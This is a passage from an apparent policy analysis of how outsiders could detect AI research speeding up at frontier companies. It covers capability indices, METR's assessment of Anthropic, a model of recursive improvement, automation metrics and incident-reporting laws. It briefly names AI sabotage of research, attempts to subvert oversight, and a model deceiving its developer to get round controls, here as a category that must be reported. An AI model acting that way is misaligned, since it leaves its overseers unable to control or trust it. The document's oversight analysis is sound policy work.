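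Past scores change too, because the method estimates all of them together and a new result for one model can shift the others. OpenAI's o3-pro was 2 points ahead of o3 in an edition with data up to December 2025, but less than half a point ahead in the September 2026 edition. Epoch AI used slightly different rules for including models in the two editions, which may explain part of the change. Still, 1.5 points is more than a month of progress, and more than the gap that a doubled pace produces in its first month in the worked example. A monitor should therefore keep a copy of every edition to check whether an alarm came from new models or from new estimates of old ones.

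The tests in the index also change. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven more benchmarks had entered the ECI by July. The index needs new tests as models outgrow the old ones, but most models do badly on a hard new test at first. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the test's difficulty when this happens. The first model to do well on it could then score too high on the index, which would look like a jump in capability. One safeguard is to calculate the index with and without the newest tests and distrust any alarm that depends on them.

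### Dating the acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit.

That date is much less certain than it looks. The analysis covered 149 models, but only 17 of them set records. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its data and reran the analysis on each sample. The middle 90% of the break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the middle 90% of the estimated speed-ups from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line.

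The method may also have put the break too early. It required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and to other models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, their line was already almost 5 points above the other, which suggests a jump followed by faster progress. Extended backwards, the two lines cross seven months earlier, in about February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet will tend to place the break between those two dates, and this one put it in April.

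With hindsight, a monitor could have raised an alarm in December 2024. The first record-setting reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, which was inside the 90% range for other models. In December, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, more than 3 points above the top of that range. A monitor at the time would have been less sure, because these scores are later estimates and the range draws on models from early 2025. The monitor also couldn't have told from a single high score whether scores had begun to rise at a different pace or had jumped once and would go on rising as before.

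It took much longer to establish that the pace had changed. Epoch AI estimated that the break came in April 2024, using data up to December 2025, 20 months later. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores, they also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their alarm required a doubling, so it would not have flagged this acceleration, which analysts now widely accept.

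Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* appeared in April 2026, two years after the estimated break. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and compared how well they predicted the later data. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on three measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, built from coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

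Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the report leaves open both the growth rate and whether the pace rose once or is still rising. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

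Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, using internal tests as well as public ones, and on that index Mythos was far above the trend of the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, reports how much the pace changed according to Anthropic's figures:

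| Where the new trend starts | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The post's title comes from the second row, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of progress. Moving the break ten weeks later more than doubled the estimate, because the line after the later break depends almost entirely on one model. The post also estimates from Anthropic's graph that scores rose from about 153 to 161, which would be only six months of progress. It concludes that Mythos was probably an outlier.

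Others thought Mythos was close to the trend, including Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's score to Epoch AI's scale, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a converted score of about 161 but suspects it is slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 159.5 that day, so a score of 161 would put Mythos five or six weeks ahead, which is well within the normal range.

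The two readings use the same scores from Anthropic, so they are not independent evidence. They differ mainly in what they compare Mythos with. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so a model could be far above Anthropic's trend while only catching up with the field. The mix of tests may also matter. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index among the strongest models.

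The UK AI Security Institute, which looked only at cyber skills, placed Mythos above its earlier trend but thought it was too early to say that the trend had changed. Todd also thought it was too early to tell, and listed in advance the evidence that would help settle the question, including whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the ECI.

For the field as a whole, later scores support the near-trend reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in late April, when the trend was at 160.1, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend was at 162.0. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the trend line was fitted partly to these two scores. But if the field had moved at 67 points a year, the record would have risen by almost 18 points between early March and Claude Fable 5's release, and it rose by 4.

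For Anthropic alone, the evidence now points to a real acceleration, though a much smaller one than the blog post's title suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on Anthropic's old trend. This is only weak evidence that Mythos was a one-off, because Mythos cost about five times as much to use and may have been a much larger model.

The stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report of the 11-week investigation described earlier. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes the benchmark result behind the estimate of a doubled pace: Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is close to the 1.86 in the first row of the table, partly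 because both figures draw on some of the same models. The 4.28 in the second row is well outside the interval.

The released models alone were compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace afterwards, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding Anthropic's three unreleased internal models, which finished training between July and October, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump hard to defend. METR was also confident that training compute had not started growing faster. In the spring, Todd had thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute, and both now look weaker. How much of the acceleration came from AI doing research is a separate question.

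The estimate still depends on choices METR had to make. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

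The clearest later evidence on cyber skills is indirect. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. This fits a real gain in AI's ability to find flaws, but the count also depends on how many people were using AI to look for them. It can't show whether cyber skills had risen above their trend or had stayed on it and reached a level where the consequences grew.

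The two cases suggest that detection outside a company takes much longer than the two or three months in the worked example. If Anthropic's pace changed in October 2025, METR's estimate came 13 months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A monitor that received the scores of internal models as Anthropic finished training them could have had the first of the three in July.

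## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but the estimate alone doesn't show why. If the reason is a bigger budget, the pace should level off when the budget stops growing. If AI systems are doing more of the research, each better model speeds up work on the next one, and the pace could keep rising without more spending. A monitor therefore needs to know how much of the research AI does, and whether that contribution is enough to keep the pace rising on its own.

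### When the loop accelerates

Chan and colleagues model the loop with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is software quality, or how much a company can get out of a given amount of compute with its current algorithms, data and code, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *E* is effective research labour, with AI systems counted as the number of human researchers who would get the same work done. λ sets how much progress speeds up when labour is added, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as the software gets better. The equation does not include limits on compute and data.

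Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, which is the pace of progress:

pace = E^λ / A^β

If a company keeps the same number of human researchers, the pace falls as *A* rises, because the easy improvements come first. After full automation, however, better software also supplies more labour. If a model needs half the compute to run, the company can run twice as many copies. If training becomes more efficient, the company can train more capable researchers instead, and Chan and colleagues assume, with some reservations, that labour grows in the same proportion. In both cases E = kA, where *k* is a constant, so

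pace = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. As *A* grows, the pace of progress rises if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each time *A* doubles, the extra labour multiplies the pace by 2.64 and the greater difficulty divides it by 2.01. The pace therefore becomes 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the length of the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on how fast better software has recently made training more efficient. The pace then reaches twice its starting value after about 9.5 months and ten times after about 17.

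A detector that needs three or four months to confirm that the pace has doubled would use up about half the time between those two points. By the time it raised the alarm, progress would already be about three times as fast as at the start.

These dates depend heavily on *r*. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Pace doubles after | Pace is tenfold after |
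|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | Never (it halves after 19 months) | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 17 months | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 9.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 5 months | 9 months |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two intervals include values below 1, so the estimates don't rule out a feedback loop that fades in those subfields.

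The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, because researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. One possible explanation is that compute grew over the same years and some of its effect was attributed to labour. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which could make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill measured labour crudely, by counting the authors who had published in each subfield. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, but at the speeds in the table the equations give impossible results. With an *r* of 1.4, for example, the pace becomes infinite after 19 months.

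The calculation's starting point is also uncertain. It assumes that research is still moving at today's pace when it becomes fully automated, but the workforce might be far larger by then. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is enough for 20 million researcher-days of work every day, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so the pace of research could jump at full automation if there were enough compute to run all the experiments.

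AI has not fully automated research anywhere yet, so a monitor also needs a version of the condition that covers partial automation. Suppose a 1% improvement in software quality (*A*) raises effective labour (*E*) by *q* per cent. Then E = kA^q, and the pace rises by itself only if r × q is above 1. If *r* is 1.4, *q* has to be above about 0.7. For example, if AI help raises effective labour by 50% while software quality doubles, *q* is 0.58 and the feedback loop fades. If it raises labour by 80%, *q* is 0.85 and the loop sustains itself.

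*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and others, uses an equivalent test, a product of three numbers in which *q* is split into two parts. It calls acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that productivity gains have not reached that point but that newer systems are probably getting close. A company can double its pace well before then, because partial automation speeds up progress even when the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

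### What could hold it back

The equation leaves out a possible limit, the compute needed for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips allows only so many tests. Whitfill and Wu's analysis, as Chan and colleagues describe it, suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final run by the same factor. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and more research might improve those predictions. Nobody knows whether better predictions would outweigh the need for larger experiments.

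Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. This suits AI research well, since an agent can change some code and quickly measure the effect, but much of biology depends on slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data might therefore slow the spread of AI's abilities to other fields without slowing the loop of AI improving AI.

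Long training runs are a more obvious obstacle late in the process. In the central calculation, software quality would double about every two weeks by the time the pace had increased tenfold, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies would have to get most of the gains by improving existing models instead of training new ones, and it is unclear how much improvement that would allow.

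METR looked for such limits at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

### Evidence that fits both sides

The remaining friction, tasks that AI can't do, is the hardest to judge from outside. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it instantly, the whole process speeds up by at most

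1 / (1 − f)

Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the share of work that isn't automated limits the overall speed-up. Automating 80% of the work makes research at most five times as fast, 95% twenty times and 99% a hundred times. A rise from 95% to 99% would therefore look minor on a chart of automation but could make research five times as fast, while a rise from 10% to 50% would less than double its speed.

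*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Some participants expected each gain to speed up the next until AI far surpassed people. Others expected progress to level off, either because each improvement would help too little with making the next or because AI could not do some tasks. Another possibility was that people would keep finding new kinds of work that only they could do, so progress would be fast but still depend on them.

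The workshop's most important finding for monitoring is that new data may not settle this disagreement. For example, models in 2025 were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could see as a sign of limited intelligence and an optimist as a software problem that would soon go away. When AI takes over a larger share of tasks, the optimist sees the loop getting stronger, while the sceptic says companies have automated the easy tasks first and will soon run out of them. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

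That seems right for a single number, but a record of particular tasks could narrow the dispute. A monitor could ask both sides which research tasks AI will still be failing at in a year, and check their answers when the year is up. It could also keep a list of the work that people still do. If the list shrinks and nothing new appears on it, the sceptics' case weakens, but if new tasks keep appearing, the case for an explosion does.

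### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, which fall into four groups according to the question they help answer:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests on research tasks; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams |
| How much does it do in practice? | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; researchers' time; headcount and performance; distribution of compute; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
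| Is progress speeding up? | Compute needed to reach a given score |
| Are people still in control? | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts to subvert research |

The last group matters for safety but says little about when an acceleration begins. Five of the others bear on that most directly.

Tests on research tasks can give the earliest warning. Toner and colleagues rank these tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting the direction of research. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, which matter most for full automation. They suggest tracking how quickly models progress through the lower levels. The tests can mislead, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data, or may do well on tidy tasks but badly on real projects.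 Trials with people help with the second problem. If teams of people and AI no longer do better than AI alone, people are probably adding little to that kind of task. These trials are expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the people are.

The compute needed to reach a given score is the closest measure of *A* in the equation. If software improvements halve it every 4.5 months, a fixed level of performance needs about one-sixth as much compute after a year. If the pace doubles, it needs about one-fortieth. That difference should be easy to see, but measured efficiency can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In a comparison by Gundlach and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that only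 trained larger models would therefore appear to have found better algorithms. The measure also doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising. Getting an accurate figure may require training models that the company has no other use for.

Software could record how researchers divide their time between doing the work themselves and directing or checking AI. A large shift towards directing and checking would be strong evidence of automation, drawn from daily work instead of a benchmark. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and time spent is a poor measure of quality. A fall in checking time is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI makes fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. The number of defects found later would help to distinguish the two.

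How a company divides its compute between serving customers and running its own AI agents shows how much it values the agents' research. If it moves chips from customers to agents, it presumably expects the research to be worth more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep systems with advanced research abilities increasingly for internal use. Ten mentioned limited compute as a reason, and one suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. The sample is small and self-selected, since 182 people were invited, but the incentive to reserve compute for internal research is plausible. The main danger for a monitor is that gains in efficiency can hide growth in the agents' work. If agents do twice as many tasks with half the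 compute per task, their share of the company's compute doesn't change.

Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = 100 × compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending

The capital share, meaning the fraction of a company's research spending that goes to compute, should rise as AI replaces staff. It is among the easiest metrics to report, because companies already have the accounts, but also among the easiest to misread. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute spending, the share rises to 86%, whether the extra money pays for millions of AI researchers or one very large training run. The metric is much more useful if the company separately reports its spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues point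 out that estimating *r* requires the same breakdown.

Headcount could be a misleading measure of automation, because a company might hire more researchers until shortly before full automation. While some tasks still need people, each person becomes more valuable as AI takes over the rest. Most other metrics of research practice also lag, since they record automation that has already happened. Companies would collect nearly all of these figures themselves, and they would have a reason to understate automation if they feared government intervention.

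### The shares that companies report

Anthropic has published two figures on how much of its work AI does, and they measure different things. AI systems wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They carried out 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. The second figure is a better guide to automation because a person may have planned every step of the code counted in the first.

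The 26% comes from a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work. If it switched to a newer model, the share could change even if the work had not, just as a new harness can change a test score. A monitor should have the old and new models rate the same sample of work.

The 26% share also can't account for METR's estimate of a doubled pace. If it represents 26% of the time people would have needed to do all the work, Amdahl's law limits the resulting speed-up to 1.35 times. Any further gain from AI has to come from work that people still lead with AI's help. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about research advancing mainly through AI assistance, with fully autonomous contributions perhaps soon playing a larger part. An index of autonomous work is therefore useful for tracking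 how much research no longer involves people, but it measures acceleration poorly.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a share of research done by AI. In September 2026 it said it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at about a third of such tasks, so they would complete fewer than one in five alone.

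In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That fits the 80% time horizon estimated earlier from OpenAI's figures, but not the 50% one. It is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents were close to running research alone.

### How much faster people say they work

Companies also ask their staff how much AI speeds them up. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company didn't say what the figure meant. It could mean that AI helps as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as having four times the staff, which would be a smaller gain because work can't always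 be divided among more people. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, including some that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Under the first meaning, a staff speed-up of *L* with no extra compute for experiments makes AI progress faster by

(2/3) · L^0.55 + 1/3

The formula assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The exponent reflects that research also needs compute, so faster staff alone bring less than proportional gains. It gives these results:

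| Staff speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | Redwood Research's best guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | Needed to double the pace | 2 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 2.9 times |

The exponent is a guess, and values from 0.3 to 0.7 are plausible. Across that range, a fourfold staff speed-up gives 1.3 to 2.1 times the pace. Anthropic claimed that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research finds this much too high and notes that another public model gives a figure of about eightfold. Anthropic's conclusion that it was far from the threshold depended on the higher estimate.

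Staff estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because the staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. Toner and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and others as evidence that AI sometimes slows programmers down.

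The wording of a survey question affects the answers. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. This trend may be more reliable than either number if people exaggerate to the same degree each time, but respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

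Counting output avoids the problem of self-reporting, but the amount of code may not reflect productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. But AI-written code may be longer, and people may ask for programs they would not have thought worth writing before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

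### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, because it used internal data and did not have to rely on surveys. In the October polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster in proportion. The conversion above supports that caution, since twice the earlier pace corresponds to a staff speed-up of about five times, less than half of what the polls suggest.

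METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR ruled out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't establish that AI was responsible, because more staff or a few good ideas could also have contributed.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's own threshold refers to making two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. By Epoch AI's index, the field moved about half as fast before April 2024 as it did afterwards. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, a pace twice that of 2024 and 2025 would be nearly four times the pace before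 April 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, reads the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. However, much of the gain since 2024 came with reasoning models, so her conclusion may depend on whether the policy counts all progress or only progress caused by AI.

Anthropic's own estimates moved towards METR's during the autumn. In its August risk report, the company said it had found no sustained doubling. It then estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of the August report with a private one and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

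Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the most useful evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the removals make the work harder to verify. He argues, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument against publication, but a much weaker one against confidential reporting to a government. A regulator could ask for the benchmark scores of internal models and the breakdown of research spending without needing to know which ideas worked.

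## How the figures reach governments

Almost no laws require companies to hand over the kind of figures that METR saw at Anthropic. Fist, Khan and colleagues observe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies disclose most information about research automation voluntarily and in limited form, or not at all. A government that wants this information can require reports by law, agree with companies to test their models, place auditors inside the companies, or estimate from outside what the companies are doing.

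Internal use makes information scarce because a model that only staff can use produces no user reports, independent research or scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model on the market produces this evidence whether or not its developer wants it to. An internal model may also be more dangerous than the version customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal model change their code or start training runs.

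### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report. The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
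| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
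| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Internal use | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Incidents and a general safety framework |
| Indicators of research automation | None | None | None | None |

The incident deadlines are short, but they apply to very few events. California's law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases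 catastrophic risk. Illinois uses much the same list, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A capability transition is not on the list. If a model became ten times better at finding software flaws overnight and nobody had yet misused it, the developer would have no incident to report. Yet the California legislature stated in its findings that incident reporting will help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge.

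The reports can contain little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York asks for the same information, according to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk. An official who received only this would know that something had gone wrong but would have little to analyse.

The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are a better way for governments to learn of a transition, because developers have to send them even if nothing has gone wrong, but they have serious weaknesses. California lets the developer replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule", whereas in Illinois the agency has to agree to the change. The developer sends a summary of its assessments instead of the test results, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in California or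 New York for checking that the summary is accurate. The law also requires summaries only of assessments of catastrophic risk. If the developer's assessment doesn't examine how fast research is speeding up, the summary doesn't have to mention it.

Gradual change can also go unreported, because developers decide for themselves when they have modified a model enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February while giving it new tools. By March it may be far more capable, yet no single change was large enough to need a new disclosure. Both state laws also require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

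Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as applying, in principle, when a company puts a system into service in the EU for its own use. The Act's exemption for scientific research probably does not extend to building commercial models. The code of practice also requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets extra tools or more computing power per answer. But the developer again decides what is material, and it must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, and most of the leading companies do their research in the United States.

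Incidents are the exception, because the code requires reports on them throughout a model's life. It allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other serious harm. But these reports cover only damage, so a regulator who receives none can't tell whether the models have stayed the same or have improved without causing harm.

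### Whether to demand the numbers

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would close part of the gap. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require companies to report an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This would make a capability reportable in itself. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is closer to the state laws. It would require, at the federal level, confidential summaries of internal risks and incident reports within 72 hours.

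Experts who agree that governments need the data disagree about whether companies should be required to provide it. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised indicators. Fist and colleagues would have companies publish most of the information on capabilities and automation voluntarily, and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents and similar matters. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants with government experience praised how freely companies already share information in private. They feared that a strict reporting duty would let lawyers decide what to share and fix a list of indicators that would soon be out of date.

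That fear is reasonable for open-ended questions, where a cautious lawyer can remove everything useful from the answer, but less so for a short list of numbers with fixed definitions. Informal sharing also depends on goodwill, which is likely to be weakest when a company has news that might lead a government to intervene. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. Officials could still ask informal questions as well.

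Governments can keep companies' figures confidential more easily than the companies' objections suggest. California already exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law and restricts access to staff who need to know. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that governments collect sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their compute, confidentially and perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets but make a sudden change at one company harder to detect. If five companies of equal size are progressing at the same pace and one doubles its pace, the average rises by only 20%.

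A regulator also has to know whom to ask. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model parameters. Kwon and Casper consider this circular, because officials need to know that a powerful internal model exists before they can request anything about it. New York partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to register, though the register lists companies and not their models.

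The penalties are also mild. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, so a company that feared losing its lead might accept the fine.

### Testing by agreement

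AI security institutes get their information by testing models themselves. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under similar voluntary arrangements. Latham & Watkins reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

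Once testing begins, this route is clearly faster because the evaluators work for the government. Nobody has to write a report, remove the trade secrets and send it to another organisation. The evaluators can also use classified knowledge that the developer lacks. Because the government runs the test itself, it doesn't have to trust the company's account of the result.

The company still chooses which models to offer and when. If it gives an institute access only shortly before release, the institute misses most of the period when the company is using the model internally. Testing also shows only what a model can do. The institute would need records to learn how much of the company's research the model actually does, and a testing agreement may not cover them.

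A government could make access compulsory. Toner and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act, a US law, as one possible basis for requiring companies to share information privately. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring government bodies or accredited auditors to evaluate systems before companies deploy them internally. This requirement would remove most of the delay, but somebody would have to define when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper note that a model can go from experiment to everyday tool without any one moment that counts as deployment.

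### Auditors inside the company

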